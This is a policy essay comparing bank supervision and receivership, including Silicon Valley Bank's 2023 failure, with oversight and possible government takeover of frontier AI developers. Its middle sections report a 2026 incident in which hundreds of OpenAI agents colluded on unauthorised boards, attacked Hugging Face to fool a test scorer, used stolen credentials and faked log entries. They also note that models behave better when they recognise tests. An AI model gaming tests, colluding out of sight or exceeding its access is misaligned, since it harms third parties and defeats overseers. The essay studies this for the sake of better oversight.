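In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than relocate. Examinations became rarer until the office rebuilt its team. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that thrifts in the district took more risk than thrifts elsewhere, and that their failures cost more. The Texas oil slump could also explain the losses, although oil prices did not collapse until 1986. Tarullo cites the study as evidence that on-site examinations make bank supervision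 more effective.

The third study suggests that access isn't enough. Federal and state examiners alternate in examining some state-chartered banks, on a fixed rotation. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that both gave the same banks, and reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios when the federal examiners were in charge. Since the rules and the banks were the same, what a bank reported about its condition seems to have depended partly on who examined it. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures.

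The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and some of the difference came from their having fewer resources. An AI supervisor could therefore be too lenient without corruption, for instance because a developer was important to the region or because the examiners had too little time.

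Tarullo concludes that studies of this kind, taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer. He adds that researchers affiliated with a banking agency wrote most of them, since few others can see confidential ratings. He also doubts that supervision is effective enough to catch serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. Three of the 30 largest US banks failed within weeks of one another in 2023.

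### What Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, quadrupled in size in a few years. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

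Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had issued 54 supervisory findings since 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. When regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023, 31 findings were still open. CCUL, a credit union trade body, reported that this was triple the average for similar banks. The oldest dated from June 2019. More than a dozen were about computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and six were about how the bank managed liquidity. Only one was about interest rate risk, and the examiners issued it in November 2022, after the Fed had raised rates six times that year.

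The supervisors' ratings were more favorable than their findings. From 2017 to 2021 they gave the bank's liquidity the highest possible rating. They rated its sensitivity to market risk, which covers interest rates, as satisfactory every year, and again in August 2022, when they lowered its management rating.

The examiners mostly missed the interest rate risk, even though they had access to the relevant information. The bank's published accounts showed what its bonds were worth at market prices. According to Tarullo, the Fed's inspector general thought the examiners were reassured by the bonds' high credit quality and did not consider how little cash the bonds would raise if the bank had to sell them. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to look at both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

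The supervisors knew a good deal about the bank's liquidity and management problems but failed to act in time. In November 2021 they told the bank that its liquidity planning fell short. That autumn they also considered rating its governance as deficient, but decided they lacked support for a downgrade because a different team had called the bank satisfactory months before. They issued the lower rating in August 2022. Such a rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to correct its weaknesses. The memorandum was still in draft when the bank failed seven months after the downgrade.

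By then the examiners had noticed more of the danger. On 1 December 2022 they sent senior officials in San Francisco and Washington a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession. The bank's clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5 per cent of their balances. The examiners explained that further withdrawals could force the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which is roughly what happened three months later.

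Nothing obliged anyone to move faster, because a supervisory finding has no automatic consequence. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had been pressed to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. Examiners were in effect being asked for proof, although their advantage was that they could act on what they observed. In 2021 staff had warned the bank to expect a separate memorandum about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

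Michael Barr, who led the review, had some interest in blaming policies that predated his arrival as vice chair for supervision in July 2022. But the review also described delays that continued after he took over, and acknowledged that the effect of the earlier policies was hard to judge. In announcing the results, the Federal Reserve (2023) itself said that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about the ones they found.

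A shortage of staff made both worse. Between 2016 and 2022 the assets of American banks grew by 37 per cent, while the number of people supervising them for the Fed fell by 3 per cent. The San Francisco team asked for 20 people in March 2021 and had 15 at the end of 2022. Its superiors in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision as "Strong" or "Effective" every year, and in 2022 they praised the Silicon Valley Bank team for its ability.

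When the bank's own models gave unfavourable results for liquidity and interest rate risk, it also changed the models' assumptions instead of its business. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning sign. The bank's examiners could see the change, but they did not respond quickly or firmly. A frontier developer could similarly change how it scores a safety test after a model fails.

Failures make supervision look worse than it is, as Tarullo also warns, because banks that examiners save do not get long public reports. Hindsight also makes decisions that seemed reasonable look foolish. Still, the case suggests that an AI law would need separate remedies for ignorance and delay, because more access would not have led supervisors to finish the draft memorandum, and a deadline for enforcement would not have made them worry about the bonds.

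### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could assume that someone at the bank knew what it owned, but in July 2026 OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to evidence implicating their own agents, and the company took responsibility on 21 July.

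If an examiner had asked OpenAI's managers on 15 July whether any of their models had attacked another company, the managers would probably have said no and believed it, so a duty of candour or a penalty for lying to examiners would not have helped.

But OpenAI did have records that could have alerted it. Its agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the company says a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the July board on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI had some of the facts but failed to put them together, much as the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank.

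OpenAI then hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this study in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke at length with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

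The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test worked, so that they could fool it. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce them. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues were able to report that the agents had been told to use only one specified method and warned that other approaches would fail.

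Their account also became more accurate as their access grew. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a broader search. They did not learn until then that a label they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of an agent coordinating much of it. To check how much was still missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A supervisor could use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over a complete set of records.

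OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates covered, so the investigators did not study the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They could not query the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search the company's infrastructure themselves. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions.

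METR depends on good relations with developers, and its staff worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stood by their conclusions. A bank examiner has less reason to worry because the bank can't refuse the next visit.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued for a deeper inquiry into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. A developer might have replaced the model by then.

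### Records and tests that a model can influence

The people who write a bank's loan files might try to mislead the examiner, but in July the AI agents themselves wanted to change the record, because they thought the scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting its past record, but they could not rule it out, partly because agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July.

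The obvious remedy is to store logs where the agents cannot reach them. Examiners would then have to verify that the logs were out of reach, which is a question about the developer's security more than its honesty.

A related weakness of tests is that models sometimes recognise them, and some behave better when they do, as researchers inside and outside the developers have found. A good result may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Bank staff also tidy up before an examination, but an examiner can visit unannounced or read emails from the month before. The nearest equivalent for a model is to compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, including use inside the company.

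The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developer's safeguards switched off, which can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test without the safeguards the company uses on public products, and Wijk and colleagues think its filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They also cite a report from the Institute about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. An examiner who demanded a model without safeguards would need somewhere secure to run it.

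### Twenty examiners and 30,000 agents

Suppose an AI supervisor assigned 20 examiners to one developer, about as many as the Fed assigns to a very large bank, and the developer had 30,000 agents running at once. That many agents is plausible, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands for the July experiments alone. Each examiner would be responsible for 1,500 agents and would have about 19 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

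An overseer could not read everything. Many of the transcripts from July ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at a normal speed. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only that long, a team of 20 would need nearly two years to read them all, and the transcripts covered less than a week of activity.

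A high ratio of employees to examiners does not by itself make supervision inadequate. JPMorgan Chase has more than 300,000 employees, or more than 15,000 for each examiner on a team of 20, and nobody expects examiners to follow them all. They check whether the bank's managers, auditors and compliance staff would catch a problem, and then look closely at a sample.

Sampling works less well for agents than for bank employees. Most employees work at human speed and know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and frauds that need hundreds of participants are hard to organise. Copies of the same model are likely to share faults. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A sample of individual transcripts might have shown one agent behaving oddly without revealing that hundreds of others were helping it. The examiners would also have been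 sampling the work of internal controls that had not noticed the attack.

Some form of automated monitoring therefore seems unavoidable. The July attack gives a fair idea of what it would have to do.

The overseer would need raw records, because the developer's own alarms might not go off. An overseer who received only OpenAI's alerts might have heard nothing until 19 July, after Hugging Face had made the incident public. The overseer would also have to compare agents with one another. Besides the messages, the cache that held the board contained almost 19 million entries. Wijk and colleagues' first inspection suggested that fewer than 5 per cent of these looked like ordinary use. A program that counted unusual traffic might have raised an alarm without interpreting the agents' reasoning.

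The monitor would have to work within hours without swamping examiners with alerts. If it watched 30,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 300 false alarms a day, or 15 for each of 20 examiners. At an hour each, one day's false alarms would take an examiner almost two working days. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would make the work manageable, but a stricter filter would probably miss more real incidents.

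Software that reads transcripts would also have weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which other copies of the same model had taken part. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets and often accepted the attackers' view of events. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. A supervisor could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, and by planting known problems in the records to see whether the software found them.

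The overseer would also need money for computing. At the rate Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's models, examining one developer for a year of 250 working days would cost about $17 million. An agency that can charge fees could afford that. If a company provided the computing free, it would control an important part of the examiners' capacity.

Tarullo thinks AI may eventually be the best hope for bank supervision too, since it could help with shortages of expertise and make it easier to check what supervisors do. A faster warning would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, because officials already had a memo about the danger three months before the bank failed. The monitor's alert would have to reach someone who has the power to stop the agents and a deadline for deciding whether to.

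### How to find out

Banking researchers could compare thousands of banks. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a supervisor could not learn much from statistics on their failures, and it should not wait for enough failures to occur. It could learn more from experiments.

The most direct way to find out whether an overseer could know enough would be to hide harmless problems inside a developer, such as an altered test score, a gap in the logs or a group of agents that communicated when they were not supposed to. A few people would know where these were. Separate teams of examiners would then look for them with different levels of access. One team might have only documents, another documents and interviews, and a third raw logs and automated monitoring. If the third team found nine in ten of the problems within a day and the first found two in ten, Congress would know which powers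 were worth fighting for. If even the third team found very few, the case for relying on supervision would be much weaker.

People who design planted problems can only hide things they have thought of. Two teams could also look independently for real problems, and comparing their lists would give an estimate of how many both had missed. Suppose one found 20, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists. If each problem was equally likely to turn up, there would be about 30 in all (20 times 15, divided by 10). The teams would have found 25 between them and missed about five. The estimate would be too low if both teams had the same blind spots, which is likely if they trained together or relied on the same software.

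A supervisor should also record who first discovered each serious incident and how long the others took to learn of it. In July, the victim raised the alarm before the developer knew its agents were responsible. If, over several years, a supervisor usually learned of incidents from the press, it would struggle to claim that it knew enough.

Public custody should have to pass the same tests. An agency holding a copy of the model's weights in July would still have needed OpenAI's logs to find the message board.

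## How a failing bank is taken over

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act, but when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, officials closed the bank within about a day and reopened it the following Monday under public control. Most American companies that cannot pay their debts go to bankruptcy court, but insured banks go through a receivership run by the FDIC.

### Why banks do not go through ordinary bankruptcy

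When a company files for bankruptcy, creditors must immediately stop trying to collect while a judge supervises its sale or reorganisation. This can suit an airline, because its planes keep flying while its lenders wait. But a bank's main creditors are its depositors, and a freeze would cut them off from the money they use for rent and wages. If depositors thought a bank might file for bankruptcy, they would probably rush to withdraw their money first.

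The government also has its own money at stake. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer for each type of account at a bank. When a bank fails, the FDIC pays the insured depositors and takes over their claims against the bank, so it is often the largest creditor. Congress created this system in 1933, after more than 9,000 banks and similar institutions suspended operations in four years.

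The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* compares bankruptcy with receivership. In bankruptcy a judge decides disputed claims and approves major steps, whereas in a receivership the FDIC decides claims itself and courts can review its decisions only in limited circumstances.

If a bank is slowly running out of capital, the FDIC has up to about 90 days to prepare. Its staff visit the bank, put its records into a secure online data room and confidentially invite healthy banks to make sealed bids. The regulator that granted the bank's charter then closes it, usually on a Friday, and the winning bidder reopens it after the weekend. If depositors run, the FDIC may have only a day or two to do all this.

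### When officials can act, and when they must

Section 1821 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Insurance Funds*, lists 13 grounds for appointing a receiver for a bank, any one of which is enough. Several are financial, for example that the bank owes more than it owns or is unlikely to meet withdrawals. Others concern conduct, such as hiding records, refusing to let examiners inspect the books or wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order.

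The OCC appoints the receiver for a national bank, and a state regulator normally does so for a state-chartered one. Since 1991 the FDIC has also been able to appoint itself if necessary to protect the insurance fund. The bank then has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the FDIC, but someone else may already own its business by then.

Section 1831o contains prompt corrective action, the capital trigger that Congress added after many savings institutions failed in the 1980s. The table shows how it works for the simplest measure, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. Banks must also meet ratios based on the riskiness of their assets.

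| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and cannot grow until regulators accept it |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing managers |
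| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of assets | Regulators must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify an alternative |

Regulators chose most of these percentages, but Congress required the last one to be at least 2 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of assets reaches that threshold while it still has $2 billion of equity on paper. If its accounts are accurate, officials can therefore close the bank before its losses reach the insurance fund.

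Regulators can choose an alternative to receivership only if the FDIC agrees, and they must review that choice every 90 days. The U.S. Code requires them to appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it became so. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that the heads of both the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

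The trigger depends entirely on reported capital, so Silicon Valley Bank never came close to it. California's regulator closed the bank for insolvency and inadequate liquidity. Both are matters of judgement, and no ratio had required anyone to consider them.

### What the receiver can do

Once appointed, the FDIC acquires all the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers. The transfer happens by operation of law, so nobody has to sign anything or call a shareholders' meeting. The FDIC can then run the bank, sell it or close it.

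It can also transfer any asset or liability without the consent of the people affected. A borrower cannot object if their mortgage goes to another bank, and a landlord cannot object to a new tenant even if the lease forbids the change. If the buyer is an existing bank, its federal regulator has to approve the deal.

The receiver can keep the contracts it wants and has a reasonable time, typically 180 days, to repudiate those it finds burdensome. Suppose a failed bank has seven years left on an office lease at $10 million a year, and the FDIC leaves after four months. The landlord can collect rent for those months and anything already overdue, but has no claim for the remaining years. Other suppliers can claim their direct losses but not the profits they expected to make.

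Many suppliers' contracts allow them to cancel if the bank becomes insolvent, but the receiver can enforce those contracts anyway. For 90 days, other parties need the receiver's consent to end most contracts with the bank or seize its property. The freeze on derivatives and similar financial contracts lasts only until 5 p.m. on the next business day, because a trading partner that cannot close its position may suffer large losses.

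Under section 1821(j), courts generally cannot "restrain or affect" the FDIC's use of its powers as receiver unless the FDIC asks them to. A creditor who thinks the FDIC is selling the bank too cheaply can't block the sale but can file a claim for money. The FDIC has 180 days to decide the claim, and the creditor then has 60 days to sue. Courts have made an exception when a receiver goes beyond the powers Congress gave it, but they interpret those powers broadly.

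If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank to take over the business. The OCC grants the charter, and the FDIC appoints between five and ten directors. The bridge bank needs no capital of its own because the FDIC can supply its operating funds. It can last two years, and the FDIC can grant up to three one-year extensions. Its staff do not become federal employees.

The FDIC could instead act as conservator and run a bank that stays open, but it almost never does. The OCC and the states have never appointed it conservator. The only regulator that has done so, on two occasions, no longer exists.

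The law usually requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank owes depositors $90 billion, $60 billion of it insured, and its assets bring in $81 billion after expenses, or 90 per cent of what depositors are owed. The FDIC pays the insured depositors in full and recovers $54 billion, so it loses $6 billion. Uninsured depositors get back $27 billion of their $30 billion. Ordinary creditors and shareholders get nothing, because depositors are paid first.

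### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the FDIC notice in Calculated Risk's *Bank Failure #1 in 2023* (2023). On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. Many of its customers had the same investors, who warned one another.

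Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Together, these withdrawals would have equaled about four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of December.

On Friday 10 March, California's regulator closed the bank in the morning, without waiting for the end of the business day, and appointed the FDIC receiver. The FDIC had no buyer, so it moved the insured deposits into a new temporary bank, which the OCC (2023) chartered the same day, and told insured depositors they would have access to their money by Monday. But most of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The FDIC promised those customers a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest, whose value would depend on how much the bank's assets sold for. Companies with millions of dollars in the bank did not know how they would pay their staff.

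The FDIC held an auction over the weekend and received no acceptable bid. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that every depositor would have access to all their money the next day. Setting aside the least-cost rule to do this required a two-thirds vote of both the Fed's Board and the FDIC's, and the approval of the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. The National Law Review quotes the officials' statement that shareholders and certain unsecured lenders "will not be protected". They had also removed the bank's senior managers. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank the same day.

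On Monday 13 March the FDIC moved all the deposits and almost all the assets into a bridge bank. It chose Tim Mayopoulos, who had run the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive. The next day the FDIC reminded suppliers by letter that they were legally obliged to keep working for the bridge bank (FDIC 2023).

On 17 March the bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group, filed for ordinary bankruptcy because it was not an insured bank. It later sued the FDIC over nearly $2 billion that it had kept on deposit at the bank.

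The FDIC extended the bidding and invited offers for parts of the business. On Sunday 26 March it agreed to sell most of it to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, and the 17 branches opened under their new owner on Monday. First Citizens took over $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion, and the FDIC agreed to share losses on some of them. The FDIC kept about $90 billion of bonds and other assets to sell later. It estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion, and later charged banks a special fee to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

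The takeover protected depositors but not the value of the business. The FDIC reported $119 billion in deposits on 10 March, but only about $56 billion was left for First Citizens to take over. Customers left even though the government had fully guaranteed their deposits. Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, compares bridge banks to a "melting ice cube" in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025). He wants the FDIC to aim for a sale over the first weekend and to run a bank itself only if necessary, and then only briefly.

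Hill also describes how poorly prepared the FDIC was for such a fast failure. Staff often needed days to run its model for comparing bids, which now takes hours. The FDIC also had to borrow heavily from the Fed to finance the 2023 receiverships. It paid a penalty rate and took nearly nine months to repay the last of the money. Its legal powers took effect at once, but it still needed cash, information and a buyer.

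### Financial groups and living wills

A large bank usually belongs to a group that includes companies the FDIC does not insure. In September 2008 one such group, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, filed for ordinary bankruptcy, and panic spread around the world. If an orderly bankruptcy seems impossible, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government make the FDIC receiver of a whole financial company, with powers much like those it has over banks.

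Two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must normally recommend a takeover. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the company is failing, that its bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private solution would prevent this. The SEC takes the FDIC's place if the company is mainly a broker, and a Treasury insurance official does if it is mainly an insurer.

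If the company's directors object, the secretary asks a federal judge in Washington for approval in a sealed case. The judge has 24 hours to rule and can consider only whether the company is a financial company and whether it is failing. If the judge does not rule in time, the receivership goes ahead automatically.

Title II covers only companies that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from finance, and the FDIC must liquidate them, not rescue them. The Treasury can lend money for the process, but creditors or other large financial companies must repay it. The government appears never to have used Title II.

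Dodd-Frank also makes the largest banking groups write resolution plans, or living wills, showing how they could go through bankruptcy without serious harm to the financial system. The Fed and the FDIC review the plans together, and in 2016 they rejected those of five of the eight largest American groups. Wells Fargo's first revision also failed, so they barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it submitted a better plan the following spring.

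Under one common plan, only the parent company fails. Its shareholders and lenders take the losses, and the banks it owns stay open. The FDIC separately requires large insured banks to help it plan for their receivership. Until 2025 it strongly favoured plans built around a bridge bank, but it dropped that requirement after its experience in 2023. It also stopped asking for speculative accounts of how a bank might fail. In June 2026 Hill said the FDIC was working on a proposal to lower insurance premiums for larger banks that could fill a data room quickly or give the FDIC temporary access to their systems, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026).

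The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar regimes. In the eurozone, the Single Resolution Board handles the largest banks. Before intervening, it must find that a bank is failing or likely to fail, that no private solution would work in time and that acting is in the public interest. It can then sell the bank, create a bridge bank, separate the bad assets or "bail in" creditors, which means cancelling their claims or converting them into shares. In June 2017 it sold Spain's Banco Popular to Santander overnight for €1. The Bank of England has comparable powers under the Banking Act 2009, and the UK Treasury can also take a bank into temporary public ownership. On 13 March 2023, the Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1.

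### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Failed banks usually leave public control within weeks, but the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not. Congress created both, though private shareholders owned them. They buy home loans from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee the payments. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, and when house prices fell, they lacked the capital to cover their losses.

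In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a regulator with powers modelled on the FDIC's. *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows the agency's director to appoint it as conservator or receiver. On 6 September 2008 the agency became conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with their boards' consent, and it replaced their chief executives. Mortgage lending continued without a break. The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses in return for preferred shares paying a 10 per cent dividend and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of their common stock for almost nothing.

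Hank Paulson, then Treasury secretary, described the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a "time out" while politicians decided what the companies should become. The politicians never agreed, and the law sets no deadline for ending a conservatorship. A bridge bank must close or find an owner within five years, but both companies were still in conservatorship in September 2025, 17 years after it began. Keeping them there was easier than the alternatives, partly because it became profitable for the government.

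In August 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 per cent dividend with one that took almost everything they earned. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $300 billion, compared with the $191 billion it had given them. The payments did not reduce what the companies owed, because they counted as dividends.

Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator is supposed to preserve a company's assets and that the FHFA had given them away. In Collins v. Yellen (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. The law bars courts from interfering with the FHFA's powers as conservator, as it does with the FDIC's, and the Court held that the agency had stayed within those powers. The Court relied on a clause that lets the FHFA act in its own best interests, which it read to include the public's. The FHFA could therefore choose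 an arrangement that was bad for shareholders.

The Court agreed that Congress had unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to fire the FHFA's director, but it did not cancel the dividend on that ground. Lower courts later dismissed the rest of the case.

Other shareholders had more success by arguing that the change broke the implied terms of their shares, and in 2023 a jury in Washington awarded them $612 million. According to the Supreme Court, the companies had paid the Treasury at least $124 billion more in the first years of the new arrangement than they would have under the old dividend.

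## Whether a frontier AI company could be taken over in the same way

An AI regulator whose last resort was to revoke a licence would struggle to make the threat believable. Suppose shutting down a developer would cost its customers $20 billion, while putting it under new management would cost the public $2 billion. Officials who weighed these costs would revoke the licence only to prevent more than $20 billion of expected harm, but would order a takeover to prevent anything above $2 billion. If the expected harm fell between those figures, the developer could ignore a threat to its licence but not a threat of takeover. In a takeover, the managers would also lose their jobs while customers kept their service.

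A halt order leaves the same managers in charge of the model weights, the engineers and the systems running inside the company. An official who ran the company could search its machines without asking permission and dismiss anyone who had hidden a failed test.

Financial collapse would be a different reason to step in. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the model weights would be sold as an asset, and creditors would want the highest price. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, bidders competed for a business whose main asset was the DNA data of about 15 million customers. The federal government can block a foreign buyer on security grounds, but it has no similar power to block a careless American buyer.

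### One weekend at a developer

In this hypothetical case, a profitable American developer runs its models partly on its own machines and partly on those of two cloud companies. Its managers have secretly continued a training run despite a final order to stop it. Congress has passed a law that lets a regulator put a developer into conservatorship, which suits a solvent company better than receivership because it aims to keep the company running. Bold marks the steps with no real counterpart in banking.

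| When | What happens | Bank power it borrows | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 p.m. | The regulator declares that the trigger has occurred | Takeover for wilfully violating a final order | Well for defiance, but **no capital ratio measures dangerous capability** |
| Friday, 5:01 p.m. | The conservator gains the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders | Transfer by operation of law | Well in the United States, less so for foreign subsidiaries |
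| Friday night | Engineers replace the managers' passwords and keys, and preserve the logs | Control of a bank's records and systems | **Nobody can be sure of having found every copy of the weights** |
| Saturday | Cloud companies learn that their contracts continue | Enforcing contracts and a 90-day freeze on ending them | Well on paper, but the bills are enormous |
| Saturday | The conservator offers staff bonuses to stay | The FDIC keeps a failed bank's staff on | Poorly, because few people could replace them |
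| Sunday | The conservator pauses the training run and saves its progress | **None** | A receiver may inherit a half-built project, but not one that could be dangerous when finished |
| Monday | The service reopens with tighter safeguards | A bridge bank | Well at first, but **no deposit insurance persuades customers to stay** |
| Within months | The company goes back to its owners under new managers, or to a buyer | Sale to another bank | Poorly, because the likeliest buyers are rival developers |

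Pausing the training run briefly would cost little. If it used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, two idle days would cost about $10 million. The conservator would then have to decide whether to resume it. A developer that stops training falls behind its rivals within months, so the government could end up returning a much less valuable company. If the conservator resumed the run, the government would be building a frontier model itself.

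Customers might leave even if the service never failed, just as Silicon Valley Bank's customers kept leaving after the government had guaranteed their money. A business can often switch to a rival's model without much trouble, and a foreign company might not want American officials in charge of a system that holds its confidential documents.

### What could trigger a takeover

A bank's capital falls as it gets into trouble, but an AI developer can become more profitable and more dangerous at the same time. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them, which is a clear financial trigger but would not cover such a developer.

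A capability threshold would be hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, found the plan far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds or how to measure them. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Frontier models already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Every leading developer's models may soon meet parts of the definition, so it would be better for deciding which companies the law covers than for deciding which one to seize.

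Capability triggers also penalise companies for disclosing what their models can do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs* discusses a "threshold problem" that arose when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. If managers could lose their company by announcing such skills, the next developer would have a reason to keep quiet.

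A trigger based on loss of control needs careful wording too. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defined the term to include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that answers in French after a user asks for English. They wrote the definition for a testing programme, where breadth does little harm, but meeting it would be a poor reason to seize a company.

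A judge could more easily verify events, such as a developer hiding records, refusing examiners or defying a final order. Congress could also add restrictions that tighten with each failure, like those banks face as their capital falls. Each developer might have to show twice a year that it could stop every running copy of a model within an hour. After one failure, it would have 45 days to submit a plan to fix the problem, and after a second it could not add compute. After a third, the regulator would have 90 days to appoint a conservator or explain in writing why not.

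The July attack is a useful test of this design. OpenAI's staff did not discover until about 19 July that their own agents were responsible, but the company then admitted it and invited investigators in. If the trigger had been the attack alone, regulators could have removed managers who were cooperating, whereas a trigger based on defiance or repeated failure would probably have left them in place. The drill could also miss dangers, because it measures how fast a company can stop a model, not whether anyone would notice that it needed stopping. Regulators would still need some discretion, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital never came near the legal trigger.

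### Copies, staff and rented machines

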